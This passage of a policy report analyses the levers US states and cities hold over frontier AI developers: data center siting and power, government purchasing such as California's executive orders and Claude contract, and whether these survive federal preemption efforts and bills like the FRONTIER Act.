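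Land is the better lever for keeping a data center out of a particular place, because a company can generate its own electricity but still needs a site. In Hilliard, Ohio, Amazon planned to power a data center with 72.9 megawatts of fuel cells. The project needed a state air permit and state siting approval, and the city's only recourse against the air permit was to appeal it. Towns have little say over electricity, and a state that wants data centers can overrule them.

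Because developers can generate power on site, a state's control over air permits matters almost as much as its control over the grid. Any developer that could afford to build a gas plant could avoid Abbott's August order, but his September order closed most of that loophole. A state that controlled both grid access and air permits could delay even the richest developer, but only Texas has enough planned capacity for such delays to matter much nationally. Delays in a smaller state would mostly push projects elsewhere.

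Neither land nor electricity has given officials any oversight of models. The Texas audit could at least help identify the companies behind more than 400 projects, which outsiders often struggle to do. The state asked about ownership, tax breaks, water and power. It could also have asked which AI developer would use each site and whether it would train models there. A regulator could use the answers to work out which data centers mattered, though not whether a model was safe.

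### What to watch in Texas and Ohio

The first useful evidence will be how Texas treats the 32 customers that had not answered ERCOT's survey by November 5. Abbott's order threatened to deny such projects grid access. If Texas connects them anyway, developers will have less reason to take the next demand for information seriously.

Researchers could then follow the rest of the queue, recording for each project the date the utility promised power, the date it arrived, and whether the company had its own power plant or was still waiting for a permit. If data centers with their own plants opened on time in 2027 and 2028 while those that depended on the grid were a year late, control over the grid would mostly slow the companies that could not afford an alternative. If both groups were late because of air permits, environmental agencies would have more leverage over frontier developers than utilities.

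How much AEP's tariff limited AI depends on what happened to the 17 gigawatts of requests that left its Ohio queue. If most of them had no land or customer, the tariff removed speculative requests and barely affected frontier developers. If the same companies built that capacity in Indiana or Texas, the tariff only changed its location. Only capacity that had a customer and was never built anywhere would show that AEP's prices had limited AI.

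## Does government purchasing change what developers do?

A government that buys an AI product can make demands about the model itself, unlike a zoning board or a grid operator. States and cities have mostly used purchasing to get lower prices, protect their data and find out what a product does. No known state or city contract has made a frontier developer train, test or release a model differently.

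### How a buyer sets terms

A government can set terms before it chooses a supplier, in the contract, and while it is using the product:

| Tool | Example | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Only companies with a published safety plan may bid | The agency rejects the bid |
| Required disclosure | The company describes the data it used for training | The agency asks again or chooses another supplier |
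| Contract clause | The company may not train models on the agency's records | The agency sues for breach of contract |
| Right to audit or cancel | The agency may see test results and end the contract early | The agency stops paying |

A government's right to cancel a contract is of little use if its employees cannot work without the product. California has kept some freedom to switch by building its own assistant, Poppy, which offers several companies' models. More than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments used Poppy in a trial before it became available statewide in July, according to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026). The state could drop one developer's model from Poppy without moving employees to a new tool.

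These terms bind only the company that signs the contract, which often isn't the developer. The California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) explains that state departments can get OpenAI's models from Microsoft, or Claude from Amazon, through the state's existing cloud contracts. They can also choose a pre-approved product from an online marketplace, or sign a separate contract with a developer or reseller. A separate contract must include the state's AI terms, but if a reseller signs it, the state has no contract with the developer.

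In July 2025, San Francisco gave about 30,000 city employees Microsoft's Copilot assistant under its existing Microsoft license. Copilot ran on a model from OpenAI, which has its head office in San Francisco, but the city bought access to the model indirectly, through Microsoft. If the city wanted OpenAI to run an extra safety test, it would have to persuade Microsoft to ask for one.

### California's order of March 2026

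Governor Newsom made the most ambitious attempt to use state purchasing on March 30, 2026. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* calls procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". It has five clauses, and all but the second had a deadline of 120 days, or July 28:

| Clause | What it ordered | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend certifications in which companies explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations | No public recommendations |
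| 2 | Review federal decisions to label companies supply-chain risks, and help agencies keep buying from any company labeled improperly | No public review |
| 3 | Recommend ways to avoid contracts with companies that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties | No public recommendations |
| 4 | Expand the state's own use of AI, with training, a pilot service for residents and a guide to collecting less data | New tools for staff, a pilot service and a data guide |
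| 5 | Issue guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video | No public guidance |

The agencies may have sent the governor recommendations without publishing them, since the order did not require publication. But nearly all the visible results come from clause 4, which concerns the state's own use of AI. The pilot service, AskCA, helps residents find public services when they are looking for a job or recovering from a disaster. The California Governor's Office's *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA* (2026) announced the service on September 9, six weeks late. AskCA runs on Claude, according to StateScoop. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit* includes advice on writing privacy limits into vendors' contracts.

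Some commentators have treated the certifications as if they were already binding. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, predicted that standards would control access to the state's market from July 28. NationGraph's *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* (2026) later reported that this had happened, but cited no document containing the standards. It counted nine AI-related requests for bids in California in 30 days, about three times the usual rate, and attributed the increase to the deadline. Several of the requests came from local bodies that the order does not cover, such as the San Diego Police Department.

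The order's text supports a more cautious reading. Clause 1 provides only for recommendations, and the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "legally modest" in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to reconsider existing contracts. Even a binding certification would only require companies to describe their own policies. Clause 1's list of subjects also omits weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, though the list is not exhaustive.

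### The Claude contract

The state's largest known step as an AI buyer came a month before the deadline. A deal announced on June 29 lets state agencies, cities and counties buy Claude at half price per user, with free training and technical help. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) mentions no new safety commitment from Anthropic. In the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), the state's chief information officer, Chris Given, described the aim as using California's purchasing power to get tools "fast and for the best price".

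The state also leaves much of the checking to the departments that buy the product. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* requires departments under the governor's authority to assess the risk of each planned use. A department that rates a use as low-risk keeps the assessment on file and proceeds, and it must send the assessment to the technology department only if it finds a moderate or high risk. The state encourages local governments to assess the risk but does not require it.

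That arrangement depends on departments recognizing a risky system, and their record is poor. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that the state had found six high-risk systems in use, a year after it reported none. Some of the six were already in use then.

Clause 2 of Newsom's order followed a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over who would set the terms for using Anthropic's systems. Anthropic barred the military from using them for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively shut it out of some military contracts, according to Newsday, and a judge then issued a temporary injunction. The department is a far bigger customer than any state, yet Anthropic had not dropped the restrictions when Newsom signed his order. If a developer will give up military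 contracts to keep its terms, the prospect of selling to California is unlikely to change its mind about something it considers important.

Newsom looked to state law rather than purchasing to strengthen oversight of frontier models. In September, the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for recommendations on changing state law, for example to place independent evaluators inside developers' laboratories. Such a law would apply to developers whether or not they sell to the state.

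### San José's coalition of buyers

Cities have tried to make up for their small size by asking vendors for the same things together. San José's staff found that companies were reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data, and officials elsewhere had the same problem. About 50 agencies joined the first meeting of the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 (City of San José, *Government AI Coalition*). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) put its membership at more than 150 the following March. The coalition has since grown to more than 600 public bodies, and more than 50 vendors take part.

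The GovAI Coalition's main tool is a questionnaire, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*. Vendors answer 23 open-ended questions about their product, including its purpose, training data and performance. Completing the FactSheet has become a first step for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members, so it works partly as an eligibility rule.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. The paper reports that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organizations use the form. Answers were best on a product's purpose, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, often for phrases that could describe almost any system. Twenty-one gave no performance results. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based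 on internal testing" without describing the test.

Vendors had reasons to be vague. The coalition publishes many of the forms, so a detailed answer could help a competitor, and some vendors treated the questionnaire as advertising. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete and leaves each agency to judge whether the answers are good. Kuehnert and colleagues volunteered with the coalition, which makes their criticism more convincing. They recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation and relying on audits, trials or tests to judge quality.

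The form also affects frontier developers only indirectly. Many vendors build their products on a model such as GPT-4 and do not know what data its developer used. Some interviewees suggested standard entries for popular models. The coalition could also ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer the questions about their own models. A request from six hundred agencies to these three developers would be harder to ignore than one city's request to a small software company.

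The coalition also offers a model contract, the Vendor Agreement, that public agencies can adapt. Membership figures do not show how many companies have signed it or which clauses they rejected. Macasero reported in The Mercury News that San José is turning the coalition into an independent nonprofit with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation. The change could help the coalition recruit members and spread its templates, but a staff able to test frontier models would cost far more than the grant.

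A city can cancel a bad AI product, but the developer can keep selling the same model to everyone else. The Markup reported in 2024 that New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, gave business owners illegal advice. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said in January 2026 that he planned to end the chatbot.

### What the business is worth

The money at stake is small. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. New York's chatbot reportedly cost about $600,000. California has not announced a total for the Claude contract, but a generous estimate is possible. Suppose Claude normally costs $30 a month per user, so the state pays $15, or $180 a year, and buys it for all of its roughly 250,000 employees:

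| Purchase | Value | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New York's chatbot, in total | About $600,000 | 0.0006% |
| Claude for every California state employee, per year (hypothetical) | $45 million | 0.045% |
| The same for all 20 million state and local government employees in the country, per year (hypothetical) | $3.6 billion | 3.6% |

Heavy use by software, billed per request, could raise these figures. But if Anthropic earned half of the $100 billion, a condition that cut its revenue by 0.1% would cost it $50 million a year. It would lose less by refusing the condition and giving up every California state employee as a customer.

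The $3.6 billion a year in the table's last row is the best reason to take purchasing seriously. No developer would lightly give up that much, so governments that insisted on the same terms could ask for much more than any of them could alone. Companies would also avoid negotiating hundreds of different contracts. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal newsletter, expects California's standard terms to affect companies' AI policies nationally or globally. That is most plausible for a promise about the model itself, since retraining a model for one customer usually changes it for all of them.

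Developers value government customers for more than the fees. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to the whole federal government for $1, according to the federal purchasing agency (GSA, 2025). A company might accept so little because a government's approval reassures other customers, or because switching products becomes expensive once employees are used to Claude. A government whose approval reassures other customers can keep bargaining with it, but if developers mainly want employees to get used to their product, a government has the most leverage before its staff depend on it. One person quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* expected many departments to switch to the new contract.

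Access to public data might be worth more than either. States hold health, tax and driving records that developers cannot easily get elsewhere. But to trade those records for safety concessions, a state would have to share more of them, which would reduce its residents' privacy. California, by contrast, is telling its departments to collect and share less.

### Buyer or regulator

A state has more legal freedom when it chooses what to buy than when it regulates. Two Supreme Court cases about labor law show when a state's purchasing counts as regulation.

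In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Wisconsin policy that banned state purchases from a company for three years if it had broken federal labor law three times within five years. Wisconsin admitted that it wanted to deter violations, and the ban applied whether or not a company's conduct affected the goods it sold. The state was therefore punishing violations of a federal law that did not allow states to add their own penalties.

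The Court reached the opposite result in *Boston Harbor* (1993), also unanimously. A Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbor required its contractors to accept an agreement in which construction unions promised not to strike. The Court allowed this because the agency was acting like a private owner who wanted one large project finished on time.

By this reasoning, a public hospital can require a developer to test a model for medical errors before doctors use it. If a state refused to buy anything from a developer that had not tested all its models for bioweapons risk, its policy would be more like Wisconsin's. The state would still be in a stronger position than Wisconsin was, because Congress has not passed a frontier safety law that the policy could conflict with, and the main House preemption bill would have left states in control of their own purchasing.

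Clause 3 of Newsom's order is closer to Wisconsin's policy, because it would deny contracts to companies that courts have already found to have broken the law. Its legality could depend on which law the company broke, because federal labor law leaves states very little room to add penalties, while many civil rights and privacy laws leave them more. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) warns that opponents could attack some of the order's requirements as "onerous" under federal AI policy.

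The legally safest purchasing terms are those most closely tied to the product a government is buying. If that product is specialized, such terms may not affect the developer's other work. But when a government buys a general model, a test that a hospital needs could improve the model for every customer.

### Contracts worth reading

California's contract with Anthropic would be the best place to look for evidence. The California Department of Technology tells agencies that each vendor's contract is on the state's purchasing website. Researchers could compare Anthropic's contract with its ordinary business terms from before and after June 2026. If Anthropic first promised California something, such as prompt notice of a loss of control, and later extended that promise to all its customers, purchasing would have changed its conduct. If the contract differs from the ordinary terms only on price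 and privacy, the state got a discount and some protection for its records, but the comparison would not show a wider change in Anthropic's conduct.

Negotiation drafts would reveal more because they would show which terms developers refused. Public records requests to San José and other coalition members might produce drafts of the Vendor Agreement with companies' changes marked.

The Hugging Face breach provides another test. Purchasing records from after July 2026 would show whether any state or city suspended OpenAI's products, demanded new safeguards or moved to a competitor. OpenAI's replies would show whether it changed anything to keep the business. If its government customers renewed without demanding changes, OpenAI would have had no reason to think its safety record affected their decisions.

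## Does state and local power survive federal challenge?

Congress could override state safety laws for frontier developers, but the president cannot do so alone. Most other state and local powers, such as zoning, setting electricity terms and suing under consumer law, would survive every AI proposal now before Congress. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. As of late November 2026, the order had not led to a court ruling against any of them.

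### Five routes and the test for each

An act of Congress is the surest way to override state law. If Congress expressly bars a type of state law, a judge mainly has to decide what the words cover. If Congress says nothing about state law, the judge looks for a conflict, such as a company being unable to obey both laws or a state rule obstructing Congress's goals. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), however, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to legislate, so a preemption clause has to regulate private parties. A bill that sets federal duties for developers should meet that test, but one that only bans state laws would be easier to challenge.

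A federal agency can displace state law only with authority that Congress has given it. In 2019, a federal appeals court threw out the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to override every state's net neutrality law, because the commission had no such authority over broadband. Since 2024, judges have also decided what a statute allows without deferring to the agency's reading.

The federal government can put conditions on money it gives to states. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the program, and it must leave the state a real choice. The Court found no real choice in 2012, when states that refused to expand Medicaid risked losing more than a tenth of their budgets. An agency also needs some basis in the statute for any condition it adds.

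Courts read the Constitution as limiting state burdens on interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California's pig-farming standards stand, although most of the farmers they affected were in other states. A state law is not invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. Courts mainly ask whether it favors local businesses over out-of-state ones, and SB 53 doesn't, since several of the companies it burdens are Californian.

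A challenger can also argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices disagreed in *Ross* about how to apply the test, and four of them would have let the pork producers' case continue. A disclosure law should pass this test easily. The highest estimate of a developer's first-year paperwork costs under New York's law is about $283,000, and the law might help prevent a catastrophe. A state rule that delayed every model release in the country by six months would be much more vulnerable.

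The First Amendment restricts a state's power to make companies speak. A state can usually require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its products if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. If the state compels a statement closer to opinion, courts may apply strict scrutiny, which most laws fail. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content.

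SB 53 requires developers to report facts, such as the date of an incident. It also requires them to explain how they judge catastrophic risk, which is partly opinion, although they choose what to write. xAI challenged AB 2013, California's law on training data, under the First Amendment, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block that law while the case continued. A ruling against mandatory safety frameworks would also endanger the leading House bill, which would make developers publish very similar ones.

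### What Trump ordered

A president can direct federal agencies, choose which lawsuits the government brings and set grant terms within the limits of a statute. An order cannot repeal a state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let President George W. Bush override a Texas court rule by memorandum, even to carry out an international court's judgment. Trump's Executive Order 14365, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore mostly tells other officials to find legal grounds:

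| Section | What Trump ordered | What limits it | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general forms a task force solely to challenge state AI laws | Judges decide each case | The Justice Department has joined one suit against a state AI law |
| 4 | The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws within 90 days | The list has no legal force of its own | Overdue in May 2026 |
| 5(a) | Commerce denies some broadband money to states with listed laws | The broadband statute | Depends on the list |
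| 5(b) | Agencies consider attaching similar conditions to other grants | The statute behind each grant | No publicized condition on a frontier safety law |
| 6 | The FCC considers a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | The FCC's doubtful authority over AI models | The 90-day deadline starts when Commerce publishes its list |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws | A policy statement is not a binding rule | Draft issued July 1, 2026, 16 weeks late |
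| 8 | White House advisers propose legislation | Congress has to pass it | Framework published in March 2026 |

Sections 5(a) and 6 depend on the list that Commerce was supposed to publish by March 11. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), a May newsletter from the law firm Jenner & Block, noted that the department still had not published it. The order's disclosure provisions are also in tension. Section 4 directs Commerce to look for state disclosure laws that violate the First Amendment, while section 6 directs the FCC to consider its own disclosure rule.

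The broadband threat covers only the federal internet subsidies left over after a state has paid for its networks. California's whole allotment is about $1.86 billion, less than 1% of one year's general fund, so this threat is much smaller than the one over Medicaid. It is also legally doubtful, because the 2021 law behind the program does not mention AI. Trump told the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband, presumably to supply the connection that *Dole* requires. The threat might still persuade a small state that needs the money and has no strong interest in regulating AI.

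The interstate commerce argument in section 3 closely resembles a theory that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put forward in September 2025. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, which published a draft from that November, pointed out the resemblance. *Ross* makes the theory hard to use against a disclosure law.

The FTC argues that a state law forcing a model to change a truthful answer would make its developer deceive customers, which federal law forbids. In comments on the draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law", according to Broadband Breakfast. Even if the FTC is right, SB 53 should be safe, because it doesn't require a model to give any particular answer.

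Section 8 says the proposed legislation should leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and the government's own purchases of AI. It makes an exception for general permitting reforms, which could reduce local control of construction. These protections apply only to what the White House asks Congress to pass, so they would not stop the Justice Department from challenging a child safety law in court.

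### The fight over Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first state AI law the federal government went to court to stop. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Polis had doubts when he signed it and asked legislators to revise it. In 2025, they postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

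In April 2026, xAI sued in federal court in Denver to block Colorado's AI bias law before it took effect, partly on free speech grounds. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law.

The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not rely on interstate commerce or federal preemption, the two grounds that Trump's order names. Neither argument would work against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

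The court paused enforcement of the law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), but it never decided whether the law was constitutional. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Repealing a law normally ends the dispute over it unless the challengers amend their suit to attack the replacement.

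The repeal came 20 days after the Justice Department joined the case, so the suit may have helped cause it. But Colorado officials had been trying to weaken the law for two years, and local businesses also disliked it. The FTC's draft statement in July used the old Colorado law as its example, although the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

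Other states went ahead with AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked for a veto. Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months after Trump's order.

### The federal government's other cases

Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, thought the Colorado case might begin a wider campaign in the courts. So far that campaign has been small, and xAI is a party to every known case:

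| Case | What the Justice Department did | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| xAI against Colorado, over algorithmic discrimination | Joined as a party in April 2026 | Colorado replaced the law before a ruling on its validity |
| xAI against Minnesota, over its ban on AI tools that make fake nude images | Filed a statement supporting xAI in August 2026 | No publicized ruling on the ban |
| NAACP against xAI, over gas turbines in Mississippi | Joined in order to end the suit | Still pending, because a judge refused to let the department dismiss it |

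In Minnesota, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement lets the government argue for one side without becoming a party. The Mississippi case doesn't test a state law because it rests on the federal Clean Air Act. But it shows that the department will also intervene to protect a developer's power supply.

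None of these cases concerns catastrophic risk, and there is no known federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. This may be because disclosure laws are harder to challenge, or because the developers have mostly accepted them and the department has so far gone to court only after a company sued.

In November 2026, the Justice Department created another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

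### The June draft

The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026, would have barred states and cities from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. Trump's order could not impose such a ban. The bill defined development as what a developer does before releasing a model, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would have kept their general laws and their rules for AI products already on the market.

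The bill would eliminate California's AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a law on watermarking AI content, according to a list from Trahan's office reported by Roll Call. It would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though its text does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting them.

In exchange, large frontier developers would have faced audits by federally licensed outside organizations. These auditors would have checked whether a developer kept its promises, as auditors in Illinois will, but they would also have judged whether the promises were good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could have received the audit reports and sued over violations, but a federal suit over the same violation would have put the state suit on hold.

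The audits and the preemption would both have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. State laws still on the books could then have come back into force. During those three years, a state that found the federal audits too weak could not have added its own.

Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft, the Washington Examiner reported. The leaders of a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They include Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who once led a task force with Obernolte. The White House was wary for the opposite reason, since it has doubted any bill with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

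### The July bill and its gaps

*The FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), the version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would displace fewer laws but with no end date. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the three states' frontier laws as the bill's targets.

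The bill's wording would be open to dispute. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they predate the bill, although the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. The three areas also do not cover direct limits on what a model may do or orders to shut one down. The shutdown power that the California governor's office proposed in November might therefore survive the bill, while the milder SB 53 would not. A developer would argue that this power conflicts with the emergency orders the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce issue, and a court might agree.

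The bill could also leave a period with weak oversight. Nothing in it delays the preemption, but the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have up to a year to hire an outside assessor after Commerce licensed the first one. Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the federal assessments began.

The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act left out the June draft's whistleblower protections. SB 53's employee protections would probably survive, since they do not require a developer to disclose, audit or report anything.

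### What the midterms changed

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors will then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. The most likely starting point is the proposal Trahan summarized in November, which would let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by late November.

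The election made a federal ceiling on state laws much less likely but did not make a strong federal law likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, far more than the Democrats have. In June, Trump chose voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, so he has little reason to sign a bill that adds federal duties and keeps the state ones.

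A compromise is still possible because many states want a federal law. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Smith expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). If Congress stays deadlocked, the state laws stay in force.

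### Which levers would survive

The table below gives a judgment on whether each route would remove each lever. The Congress column covers the June and July texts, not every law Congress could pass.

| Lever | Congress | Agency rules and grant conditions | Interstate commerce and First Amendment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosure laws | Yes | Unlikely without new authority | Possibly in part | The July bill's sponsors name these laws as targets, and parts of a safety framework resemble opinion |
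| Binding standards and shutdown orders (proposed) | June: mostly yes. July: unclear | Unlikely without new authority | Possibly | They would change a product that people use in every state |
| Attorney general suits under general laws | No | No | Mostly no | Both bills keep general laws, and companies have no right to mislead customers |
| Employment law | No, except perhaps SB 53's whistleblower clauses in June | No | No | The ban on non-competes covers every industry |
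| Zoning and permits | No | Unlikely | Only if local rules favor local companies | They apply to buildings, not models |
| Utility terms | No | Partly, through federal energy regulators | Unlikely | States keep control of retail electricity |
| Purchasing | No | Grant conditions could add pressure | Only if the state is really regulating | The July bill explicitly protects it |

Attorney general suits may be the most durable way for a state to affect how a developer treats its models. On October 14, eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that none of them needed a law about AI. Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face breach also rests on general laws.

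If a judge ordered OpenAI to hire an outside auditor, the company could still argue that the order created a new audit duty of the kind the July bill forbids. California would reply that the order enforced a general law. The state would probably win, but the dispute could take years.

The AI bills are about models, so they don't threaten state and local power over zoning and electricity. Congress could still override local control of data centers with a separate law on permits or the grid, and the White House has kept that option open. For now, the powers safest from federal override are mostly those that give a state the least information about what a model can do.

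### Ceiling or floor

Whether the next Congress makes its frontier law a ceiling or a floor would settle more than any other pending decision. A ceiling like the July bill's would end most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law at once. It would also block much of what the governor's office proposed in November, including compulsory outside testing. A floor would let California adopt those proposals if they were more protective than the federal rules, so much would depend on who decides whether they are.

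If Congress does nothing, the most important case would be a First Amendment challenge to SB 53's safety framework requirement, which nobody is known to have filed. A developer that won it could defeat the same requirement in New York and Illinois, and probably in a federal law as well. No pending case could settle as much. A ruling on Colorado's old law would have little bearing on catastrophic risk, and one on AB 2013 would concern only training data.
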